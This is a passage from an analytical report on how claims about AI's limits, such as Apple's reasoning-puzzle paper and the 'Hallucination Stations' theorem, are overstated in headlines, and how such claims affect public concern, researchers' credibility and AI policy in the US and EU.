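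Marcus's post was more cautious than its reputation suggests. Its title, "A Knockout Blow for LLMs?", is a question, and Marcus told readers early on that the argument had a weakness. He expected language models to remain useful for coding, brainstorming and writing for at least another decade, and wrote that the field of neural networks was not dead. But he also concluded that anyone who considered language models a direct route to a beneficial AGI was fooling themselves, a claim the puzzle results could not establish. Two readers commented below the copy on the Communications of the ACM website that they had got models to solve the Tower of Hanoi with eight and nine discs.

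In the headline of Tangermann's article, the news site Futurism called the Apple paper "damning" and extended its criticism to "the Entire AI Industry". The Apple team had found that models wrote less on the hardest puzzles although they had tokens to spare. Tangermann paraphrased this as models struggling "even with sufficient training", which changed it into a claim about what training can achieve. The team had not experimented with training at all. He did keep the "may" when he quoted the sentence about fundamental barriers at the end of the article.

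A correction to the Apple paper that Lawsen wrote as a joke reached a large audience. Kellogg (2025), in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, noted that it contained some legitimate criticisms. VentureBeat covered it at length and mostly favourably, reporting that asking for a program instead of a list of moves "eliminated the collapse entirely". Lawsen's small test could not support that claim, and the report also repeated his mistaken explanation that the models had run out of room to write their answers.

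The popular correction was also overstated, and its errors made it easy for Marcus to dismiss the Apple paper's critics, some of whom were right. Most people who had seen only the headlines probably never opened the paper's revised version.

### "Mathematically incapable"

Sikka and Sikka put *Hallucination Stations* online on 10 July 2025, and it attracted little attention until WIRED covered it in January 2026. The abstract limits its claim to tasks "beyond a certain complexity". Vishal Sikka left that condition out when he told WIRED, "There is no way they can be reliable."

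Futurism then reported on the WIRED article. In *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, Landymore quoted the condition about complexity in his first paragraph but added that the level was "pretty low". The headline omits the condition, and "functional work" could mean anything from booking a flight to answering email. Landymore reported Vishal Sikka's view that other components can overcome a language model's limits only in the last paragraph. Someone who read just the headline would have understood nearly the opposite of what Sikka believes about complete systems.

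Programmers corrected the claim in forum threads and on professional sites, where most readers were probably technical. Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs*, an essay for web professionals, describes the pattern: "The headline travels. The assumptions don't." It points out that agents use tools the theorem leaves out, but it accepts the theorem as true and tells readers that the proof behind such a headline is almost certainly correct. This is too generous to *Hallucination Stations*, since many of the tasks the theorem rules out fit within its own computation budget.

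The essay also discusses the claim that AI cannot improve itself, which bears more directly on AI risk. Hector Zenil of King's College London studied a model that trains repeatedly on its own output while the share of fresh outside data shrinks towards zero. He proved that, under these and some other assumptions, the model gets worse until it settles in a degraded state. A blogger presented this as proof that self-improvement in language models is "mathematically impossible". Zenil had written that his results do not rule out every form of self-improvement, and he excluded systems that check their work against something external, such as a proof checker. Anyone who believed the blog post could wrongly dismiss one of the main ways AI might become dangerous.

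### Press releases and the news

Researchers have studied how claims become exaggerated between paper and headline in much more detail for health research than for AI. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the journal articles they described and the 668 news stories that resulted.

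A press release or news story counted as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article, for example by giving readers stronger advice, applying an animal study to people, or presenting a correlation as a cause. An example of the last is changing "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" to "drinking wine increases cancer risk". Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study using releases from 2014 and 2015.

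| Kind of exaggeration | Releases from | Exaggerated releases | Exaggerated news after an exaggerated release | Exaggerated news after an accurate release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advice | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Correlation presented as cause | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Animal study applied to people | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
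| | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

The results for causes and animal studies are very similar in the two periods. The result for advice did not hold up, perhaps because the measure was poor. It would have counted a press officer as exaggerating for adding a sensible warning against eating too much chocolate.

Journalists rely heavily on press releases for science stories, so much of the exaggeration in the news probably comes from the releases. These figures do not prove this, because, as Sumner and colleagues acknowledge, some journal articles may lead press officers and journalists to make the same exaggeration independently. Sumner and colleagues place most of the responsibility on the scientists, who usually help draft the releases and approve them.

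It is less clear whether exaggeration attracts coverage. In both British studies, exaggerated press releases got news coverage slightly more often, but the differences could easily have been due to chance. Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage.

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) describes a randomized trial of more cautious wording in 312 press releases from nine British press offices. The researchers randomly assigned each release to receive suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, a suggested sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect, both, or neither. Journalists covered 55% of the releases whether or not the researchers had suggested more accurate wording.

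The effect on the news was small. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories when the researchers had suggested better wording and in 52% when they had not, partly because press offices could refuse the suggestions and many of the releases that received none were already cautious. When Adams and colleagues compared releases by their final wording, the difference was much larger, 60% against 32%, but this comparison was no longer randomized. Even when a release explained whether the study could show cause and effect, only about 20% of the resulting stories did so. Stories would probably include a condition like "unless NP has fast randomized methods" no more often.

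Quoting an independent expert might reduce exaggeration in news stories. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* (Bossema, Burger et al., 2019) found that only about 7% of British and Dutch health stories contained a new quotation from an independent expert. The odds that a story exaggerated a causal claim were 2.6 times higher without one. This may be partly because careful journalists are more likely to call an expert. The value of an outside opinion also depends on how carefully the expert scrutinizes the result, and Marcus, the outside commentator most closely associated with the Apple paper, broadly agreed with it.

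Of the AI cases, only Radboud's closely followed the route from press release to news. The Apple paper spread through X, and *Hallucination Stations* spread through an interview. But in every case, the researchers used strong words before any journalist did. This fits findings from health research that exaggeration often starts with researchers and their institutions.

### Corrections get less coverage

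Newspapers prefer new findings to later checks on them. In *Why Most Biomedical Findings Echoed by Newspapers Turn Out to be False*, Gonon, Konsman and colleagues (2012) identified 47 scientific publications from the 1990s on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that had led to 347 newspaper articles, then followed the research on the ten most widely covered findings until 2011. According to the summary in a later paper, *Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies*, further research refuted or greatly weakened most of these findings, and newspapers almost never told their readers.

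A larger study found a smaller imbalance. In *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers*, Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues (2017) searched for newspaper coverage of 4,723 individual studies and 306 meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Newspapers covered 156 of the individual studies (3.3%) and five of the meta-analyses (1.6%), so a meta-analysis was about half as likely to make the news as an individual study.

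Even a formal retraction may get less attention than the original article. *Media and social media attention to retracted articles according to Altmetric* compares 3,097 retracted articles with their retraction notices, using a score based on attention in the news and on social media. The article and the notice typically scored about the same, but among the 168 articles that had been popular, the original scored higher in 156 cases. Some difference is expected when researchers select articles for the attention they received, but in ten cases the retraction notice got no attention.

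None of the AI papers was retracted. Guerzhoy's reply is an argument about a proof, which is harder to report than a retraction, so his correction was unlikely to receive as much coverage as Radboud's release.

### When people do see the correction

People who see a correction may still believe some of what they first read. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In a typical experiment, described in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, people read a made-up news report about a waterworks that closed after many fish died. The report first blames a company for dumping toxic chemicals, then withdraws the accusation for lack of evidence. Many readers still tend to think the company should take responsibility.

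Researchers have disagreed about how well corrections of science misinformation work. A 2023 meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk it were, on average, not successful. After they corrected some coding errors, the average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues replied in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) that this result came from averaging two different things.

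Suppose people's belief in a false claim is 40 out of 100 before they read about it, 80 afterwards and 60 after a correction. The correction lowered belief by 20 points but left it 20 points higher than at the start. The meta-analysis counted the first figure as positive and the second as negative, so they average to zero. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost would wrongly suggest that the diet had no effect.

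In their reply to Butler and colleagues, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended the combined measure as a test of whether corrections outweigh the misinformation that remains. They noted that only 28% of the experiments had measured both effects. But they agreed that corrections have some effect, and estimated the effect of the correction alone at 0.39 standard deviations. Simmons got 0.48 from the same data with a slightly different method, and warned readers not to cite either kind of average because the studies differ too much. The safest conclusion is that corrections usually reduce a false belief without removing it.

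The dispute was also about how often later papers overstated the meta-analysis's findings. Butler and colleagues found that 18 of 52 later papers cited it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect. Chan and Albarracin checked the same 52 papers and found only six.

This suggests that someone who read that Apple had proved AI cannot reason, and later saw a good correction, would probably still think somewhat less of AI's abilities than they did before reading the claim. Nobody seems to have tested this. The experiments also ensure that participants see the correction, which a newspaper cannot do for its readers.

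### Experiments with headlines about AI

The closest evidence on headlines and AI risk comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ only in topic.

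The headlines about survival made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The third study also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. The researchers found no consistent sign that people became less concerned about immediate harms, which every group rated as more likely than existential ones.

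These experiments show that a few headlines can shift beliefs about what AI might do, at least briefly and by a small amount. Headlines about AI's limits could plausibly shift them the other way, but no group in the experiments read claims that AI cannot do something, and no published experiment appears to have tested the effect of such claims directly.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises more when people hear about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They wanted to find messages that mobilize people, so they did not test claims about AI's limits.

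Much of the concern in both studies is about lost jobs, misinformation and other harms that don't require AGI, which is a reason to expect impossibility claims to have a limited effect on overall concern.

Researchers could fairly easily test how overstated headlines affect public views of AI. They could show one group a headline such as "Scientists prove AI can never match humans", a second group an accurate version that states the result's conditions, and a third group nothing. They could then ask people how capable and how dangerous they think AI is and whether they support regulation, and ask again after showing a correction. If answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of about one point, 250 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 points. Asking again some weeks later would show whether the effect lasts.

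### Public concern in 2026

American polls show no sign that claims about what AI cannot do have made the public complacent. In AP-NORC's "Most adults think AI is developing too fast" (October 2026), 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys in "No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI" (November 2026) and found more negative than positive views in all five.

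*The guarded engagement loop* cites surveys from before this year in which many Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and more thought it harmful than beneficial. It also cites evidence that negative wording in headlines attracts readers, which gives news outlets a reason to emphasize risk. Words like "damning" and "collapse" can make a story about AI's limits sound alarming even when it implies that AI is less powerful than people feared.

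The polls cannot show what effect the impossibility claims had, because nobody knows whether more than 73% of people would have worried about human survival without them. Other things also affected opinion over the same period, including new models and news about jobs. The questions also do not measure belief in AI's limits. Someone can think both that AI reasons badly and that companies are developing it too fast.

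A real effect could easily be too small for a national poll to detect. Suppose 5% of adults saw the claim that Apple had disproved AI reasoning, and it reduced the share of them who were worried by ten percentage points. The national figure would fall by half a point, while the margin of error in a poll of 1,000 people is about three points. Even if 30% of adults had seen the claim, the fall would be about as large as the margin of error.

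## The credibility of researchers

When a claim that AI cannot do something proves false, people may trust its author less, and perhaps other sceptics and the whole field too. Hubert Dreyfus and Gary Marcus each spent decades arguing that a leading approach to AI had limits, and each was right about some limits and wrong about others. A fair account also has to include researchers who promised too much and were wrong.

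### Hubert Dreyfus and the chess program

Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT, wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He reviewed research on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In each area he found early success on simple problems, then optimistic announcements, then unexpected difficulty.

Dreyfus was good at exposing exaggerated claims about AI. W. Ross Ashby, a leading figure in the field, had praised a program for finding a geometry proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus pointed out that the theorem was an elementary one about isosceles triangles, and that Pappus had given the proof in about 300 AD.

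Dreyfus thought that programs were running into trouble because people rely on three abilities that explicit rules leave out. A chess player notices the promising part of the board without checking every move. People can tell what matters in a problem. They can also understand a sentence well enough without settling every ambiguity. He concluded that significant progress on tasks that need these abilities would require "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the only model was the human brain.

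Dreyfus also wrote that no program could yet play even amateur chess. In 1967 Seymour Papert arranged a game between him and Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost. Dreyfus protested that he had never said computers would not play chess. His sentence did describe only the programs of 1965, but he had also offered a theory of why programs could manage checkers and not chess. One game against an amateur was weak evidence against that theory. Deep Blue's victory in 1997 was much stronger evidence, because Deep Blue ran on digital hardware and relied heavily on searching through moves.

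In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine a method as a reason to believe that none existed. Stager and Martinez, in *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, report that Papert distinguished "Turing Barriers", which no machine can ever pass, from "Theory Barriers", which last only until somebody understands the problem better. The halting problem is a Turing Barrier, while face recognition turned out to be a Theory Barrier. The distinction is useful, but Papert's own judgement was fallible too. In 1969, he and Minsky published their guess that extending perceptrons to several layers would prove sterile.

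Dreyfus looks better in hindsight than he did to his colleagues. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, judged Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. But Muehlhauser also found his wording careless. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a digital computer programmed with explicit symbols and rules. Neural networks running on digital computers now do many of the things he called impossible, so many of his claims were false as he worded them.

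Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, came close to the same view in 1961, when he told a panel that efficient machines for recognising patterns or translating "may require a different type of computer". Because he said "may", his statement has not needed correction.

Dreyfus recalled that colleagues working on AI at MIT didn't dare to be seen having lunch with him. It is hard to attribute this shunning to a failed claim, because the hostility began in the 1960s, when his predictions that AI would run into difficulty were holding up well. He had provoked it partly by comparing the field to alchemy. He went on to a long career at Berkeley, and by the 1980s some researchers in robotics and neural networks had arrived at similar ideas.

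### Herbert Simon's forecasts

One of Dreyfus's main targets was Herbert Simon, a founder of AI. In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important mathematical theorem, and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. In October 1960 the chess program that Simon had written with two colleagues lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

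Simon's chess forecast came true thirty years late. AI has now proved important theorems as well, but most theories in psychology are still not programs. Simon was right about what machines could do in chess and mathematics, but he badly underestimated how long it would take. Dreyfus was a better guide than Simon for planning research in 1965, but a worse guide to what digital computers would eventually do.

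Simon also wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate this forecast, because Simon expected humans to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as rough manual work and face-to-face service. That expectation qualifies Simon's prediction about employment more than his claim about capability, since people can have a comparative advantage even in work that machines can do.

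Some famous failed predictions may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

Simon's forecasts did no visible harm to his career. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 1975 and won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. The field seems to have suffered more than he did. In 1973 Lighthill compared forecasts of this kind with the results, and Muehlhauser found that after about that year few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they had learned from the earlier excessive forecasts. Only three of the forecasts he examined date from between 1971 and 1992. In 1984 senior researchers warned their colleagues that high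 expectations could end in an "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding.

Even at the height of the optimism, the boldest forecasters were unusual. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level computing systems within 20 years and 42% thought they were more than 50 years away.

### Gary Marcus's record

Marcus has made many more public statements about AI than Dreyfus or Simon did, and several of them are specific enough to check.

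| Date | Statement | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Deep learning "is hitting a wall" (the title of an essay) | Fell |
| December 2022 | GPT-4 will still hallucinate and reason unreliably | Held when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 |
| June 2025 | Models score zero on hard programming problems they cannot have seen | Right about the models in that test, but fell as a limit within months |
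| June 2025 | Models are "suspect" on anything but familiar problems | Fell as a general rule, though models remain unreliable at much ordinary work |
| June 2025 | Language models will stay useful for coding and writing for at least a decade | Has held so far |
| June 2025 | Language models alone are not a direct route to AGI | Open |

The programming claim came from LiveCodeBench Pro, a test designed to exclude problems that might have appeared in models' training data. Marcus, who had been writing since 1998 that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training data, took the result as support for his view. But the problems at the 2025 ICPC, the leading university programming contest, were also new. OpenAI's system solved all 12 and the best human team solved 11, as The Decoder reported in "OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest" (2025).

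In the same post Marcus approvingly quoted an engineer who called language models "decent solvers of already solved problems". That description doesn't fit the mathematics of autumn 2026, when AI systems solved problems that had been open for decades. Marcus could fairly reply that he has long wanted neural networks combined with symbolic tools, and that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis relied on Lean, a symbolic tool. This defence supports his views on how to build AI more than his estimates of how far the existing approach would go.

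Gary Marcus has offered bets that others could hold him to. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2029, which Musk did not accept. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, about how many of ten listed tasks AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Neither deadline has passed.

Six statements are too few to calculate a success rate, but they suggest that Marcus is more reliable about the faults of present systems than about how long those faults will last. His wrong predictions don't seem to have lost him his audience, since the Guardian was still using his verdict on the Apple paper three years after his essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall".

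### Scoring forecasts in bulk

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates often differed by fifty years. About a third were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the suspicion that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. The data did not support it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

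Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" rather than a model or an argument, so Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, among others, appeared as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong supplied new figures.

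| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but the groups look different. The people trying to build AGI were the most optimistic, perhaps because they knew more or because optimists choose that work. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* treats this self-selection as a plausible source of bias towards early dates, but still considers AI predictions fairly informative.

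The finding is still sometimes cited without the correction. Almost nine years after Grace's post, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, repeated that expert predictions are "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions".

The database also can't be used to determine whether sceptics or optimists have the better record. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in an edited version came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Armstrong and Sotala also put claims of impossibility in a separate category and left them for later work. Such claims are hard to score anyway. Unlike a forecast for 1967, a claim that AI will never do something has no deadline, so it can be proved wrong, but waiting can't prove it right.

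### What it costs to admit a mistake

Psychologists have tested how people judge scientists whose findings fail. Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, asked 4,786 American adults to rate a "Researcher X" who had published an interesting result, then to rate X again after various later events. The table gives the change in ratings, measured in standard deviations.

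| What happened next | Perceived ability | Perceived ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Another researcher repeated the study and got the same result | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| X repeated it, got a different result and published that | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| X repeated it, got a different result and dismissed it | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| X moved on without checking | −0.50 | −0.40 |

Publishing one's own failure raised perceived ability as much as being right did, and raised perceived ethics more. X lost some standing when someone else's attempt failed, especially if X criticised the attempt, but gained standing by accepting the result or investigating the difference. A smaller sample of 313 psychology researchers gave similar answers, but they also thought that a scientist with exciting but uncertain results was more likely to get a job and be celebrated than one with dull but certain results. Bold claims may therefore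 help a scientist's career even among people who disapprove of them.

Scientists appear to overestimate how much a failed replication damages their reputation. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another laboratory had failed to reproduce a finding. On a five-point scale of reputational damage, those who imagined the finding was their own expected 2.87, while those who judged another scientist gave 2.24. They rated the damage to the other scientist lower when that scientist admitted the mistake (2.09) than when the scientist stood by the finding (2.38).

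Admitting doubts or mistakes doesn't improve every kind of trust. In the first experiment in *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021), 337 people read an interview with a fictional psychologist. He seemed more honest and well-meaning when he volunteered doubts about an old study, but no more expert, and readers found his future work no more credible. His willingness to adopt better methods mattered much more, raising credibility from about 2.9 to 4.2 on a six-point scale. The paper also describes an earlier experiment, closer to the AI cases, in which readers thought a science blogger less expert but more honest when the blogger admitted overgeneralising some results.

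Trust in scientists also depends on how good their work seems. In *‘Follow the science’*, a 2024 study of British and American respondents, describing a scientist's work as high quality instead of low quality raised trust by 27 percentage points, more than any other trait tested. If the public takes a failed claim as a sign of poor work, admitting the error gracefully may not make up for the lost trust.

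For AI researchers, the effects probably have the same direction but not the same size. The participants judged strangers from a few sentences and had no stake in the outcome, whereas Marcus and his opponents have followers who want them to be right. Ebersole and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study rival camps or existing reputations. A failed replication also casts doubt on the finding itself, while in many of the AI cases the theorem or experiment still holds and only the broader claim is wrong, which should make the error easier to admit. Lance Fortnow admitted his error in a few lines, writing that he had failed to imagine AI finding proofs so soon, though nobody has measured how this affected his reputation.

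### Sound limits and unsound ones

A reader who learns that one famous claim about AI's limits was false might stop listening to all such claims. The nearest documented case is Dreyfus, whose mostly sound criticisms AI researchers largely ignored or misrepresented, according to Muehlhauser. It is unclear why. His sweeping language made him easy to dismiss, but engineers may also have resented a philosopher calling them alchemists. The historian Daniel Crevier thought that a less aggressive Dreyfus might have prompted useful changes much earlier. The case also doesn't show an old failure discrediting a new warning, because his good and bad arguments appeared in the same report.

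The idea that false claims about the limits of current AI lead people to disregard true ones is conjecture. Specialists seem able to tell the two apart, since they still test and refine the proven limits on what a transformer can do in a single pass. Other readers have less knowledge to judge by, and someone who has seen agents described as "mathematically incapable" complete paid projects could easily dismiss the better-supported finding that models are poor at evaluating their own work.

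A failed claim may also do little harm to its author's reputation among people who like the conclusion. Papert complained in 1968 that many of Dreyfus's admirers showed "no concern for the quality of his arguments". Stager and Martinez, who admire Papert, see this happening again in posts and newsletters that present Dreyfus as a prophet whom the experts punished for being right. Those retellings tend to leave out what he said about chess and translation.

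### People who warn about AI risk

Impossibility claims could also damage the credibility of people who did not make them. If the public believes a proof that AGI is out of reach, anyone warning about AGI looks foolish, and might look wise again once the proof fails. Only the first step is documented, that some authors use limits on AI to argue against fears or expectations of AGI. Landgrebe and Smith promised "artificial intelligence without fear", and van Rooij and colleagues called claims that AGI is inevitable false and misleading. No published study seems to have measured whether trust in people who warn about AI fell as a result, or recovered later.

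The recovery of credibility is the more doubtful part. People would have to remember who had said what and hold the failed claim against its supporters. Within a week of the Riemann proof, Olle Häggström's colleague had instead moved on to a new limit, AI's supposed lack of creativity. The failure of an impossibility claim also removes only one objection to a warning, because showing that AI can do something dangerous does not show that it will.

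People who warn about AI have also made forecasts that failed. In 1959, I. J. Good described how machines might design ever better machines in an "explosion" of intelligence. In 1962 he guessed that this would happen in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date of an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. The public can remember a missed date like that more easily than a flaw in someone else's theorem.

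## Effects on AI policy

A missed forecast can also influence governments if officials take it as proof that the predicted danger will never come. In August 2025, two White House advisers argued that fears about AGI had proved wrong. Neither cited a research finding about AI's limits, but their statements are the clearest case of senior officials using a claim about what AI cannot do, or cannot do soon, to argue for less concern.

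### "Effectively proven wrong"

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and it disappointed many people who had expected a leap. Two days later David Sacks, President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" ("doomer" is a mocking word for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe). According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, his main point was that fear of one model dominating all others now looked far-fetched. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted the whole post with approval.

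Sacks said the doomers had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence". He countered that the leading models had similar benchmark scores, that companies kept overtaking one another, and that models were specializing in areas such as coding or mathematics. He added that models still needed people to set their goals, prompt them heavily and check their output.

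The similar scores are good evidence that no company was far ahead in August 2025. They are weak evidence of how capable the whole group might become, since companies with similar scores may all be improving quickly. The best-known version of the prediction, a scenario called *AI 2027*, put AGI in 2027, so the absence of a take-off in 2025 could not refute it. Part of the claim about prompting was soon out of date, because most of the mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 came from a single prompt. Sacks did acknowledge that the situation "could change".

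He also called predictions of mass job losses overhyped. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, contrasted this with a survey that linked nearly half of a sharp rise in layoffs that July to AI and "technological updates".

Later that month Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, posted on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong" (quoted in the newsletter Transformer, *AI's child safety failures are becoming unignorable*). He promised to write about his reasons separately. In early September, Mowshowitz (2025) complained in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* that the only reason anyone had heard so far was GPT-5.

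One model from one company is weak evidence. GPT-5 was a small improvement on OpenAI's previous models but a very large one on the original GPT-4, which was two years older. Mowshowitz thought Krishnan's view was reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year, but he rejected it for a period of several years. The longer period matters more for policy because laws take time to pass and companies need time to comply.

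Even a clear slowdown would have been evidence about when AGI might arrive, not about whether it could. Krishnan described a judgement about timing as if it had been proved. He seems to have made the same mistake when a co-creator of *AI 2027* pushed back its dates. According to Marcus, Krishnan was angry at having been misled, but the co-creator was still forecasting AGI, only for a later year. Marcus himself, according to Mowshowitz, estimated that AGI was about 8 to 15 years away. Few readers would have guessed this from his New York Times essay, whose headline said that the "fever dream" of imminent superintelligence was breaking.

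### Policy before GPT-5

The Trump administration had turned against AI safety rules months before the Apple paper came out in June 2025. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring AI companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government before release. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

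In *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, Mowshowitz argued that disappointment with GPT-5 could not have caused the administration's existing AI policies. The administration had already agreed to supply chips to the United Arab Emirates and was treating AI competition as a contest for market share. He still feared that a false impression of stalled progress would lead to worse decisions later.

Krishnan told Axios (*How the White House defines the AI race with China*, 2025) that the race was about getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications. Selling widely is a sensible way to win such a race if AGI is far off, but if AGI is near, exported chips might help a rival build it first. Officials who wanted to export therefore had a reason to welcome the claim that AGI was not imminent.

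Officials may also have believed it sincerely. Dean Ball, who had recently left the White House, said that most people in the administration thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, was "overblown and unlikely to happen". That disbelief probably made regulation seem less urgent. But it appears to have come from general scepticism about forecasts, and there is no sign that any official based it on a theorem or a puzzle experiment.

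Some companies were also playing down AGI. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company knew how to build AGI, but by the summer he was calling it "not a super-useful term". In *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025), Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said that playing down AGI was a way to avoid regulation. He may be right, but GPT-5's poor reception would also explain the change.

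### Limits papers in official documents

No known hearing, consultation, impact assessment or official report cites the Radboud article, the Apple paper or the hallucination theorems as a reason to delay or weaken a rule. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the records are very large and nobody appears to have searched them systematically. The White House received more than 10,000 comments on its AI Action Plan alone, and some of them may well mention one of these papers. Still, the recent papers were not written for a government, unlike the ALPAC and Lighthill reports, which governments commissioned to help them decide what to fund.

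In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that AI was expected to approach human reasoning "next year". That November more than 70 AI scientists asked her to retract the statement, RTÉ reported. In a letter quoted by peberanek (2025) in *AI a velka ocekavani 4*, they objected that such forecasts came from technology executives with something to sell and did not rest on "empirical evidence and formal proof".

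The scientists were right to ask for independent evidence. But it is unreasonable to demand formal proof of a forecast, as van Rooij and colleagues did when they asked anyone who calls AGI inevitable for a provable method. Von der Leyen's forecast has held up fairly well in mathematics, though models tested by Epoch AI still do worse than Epoch AI's staff at ordinary research.

Shrishak and Birhane, who co-wrote the letter, argue in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025) that speculation about AGI was shaping the EU's plans and spending. They cite a strategy document in which the Commission expects the next models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", and a plan to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. They also cite the Commission's chatbot project, at about €7 million over three years, and nearly €200 million in earlier cloud contracts.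 The strategy document supports their argument, but the cloud contracts add little, because a large administration needs cloud computing whether or not anyone builds AGI.

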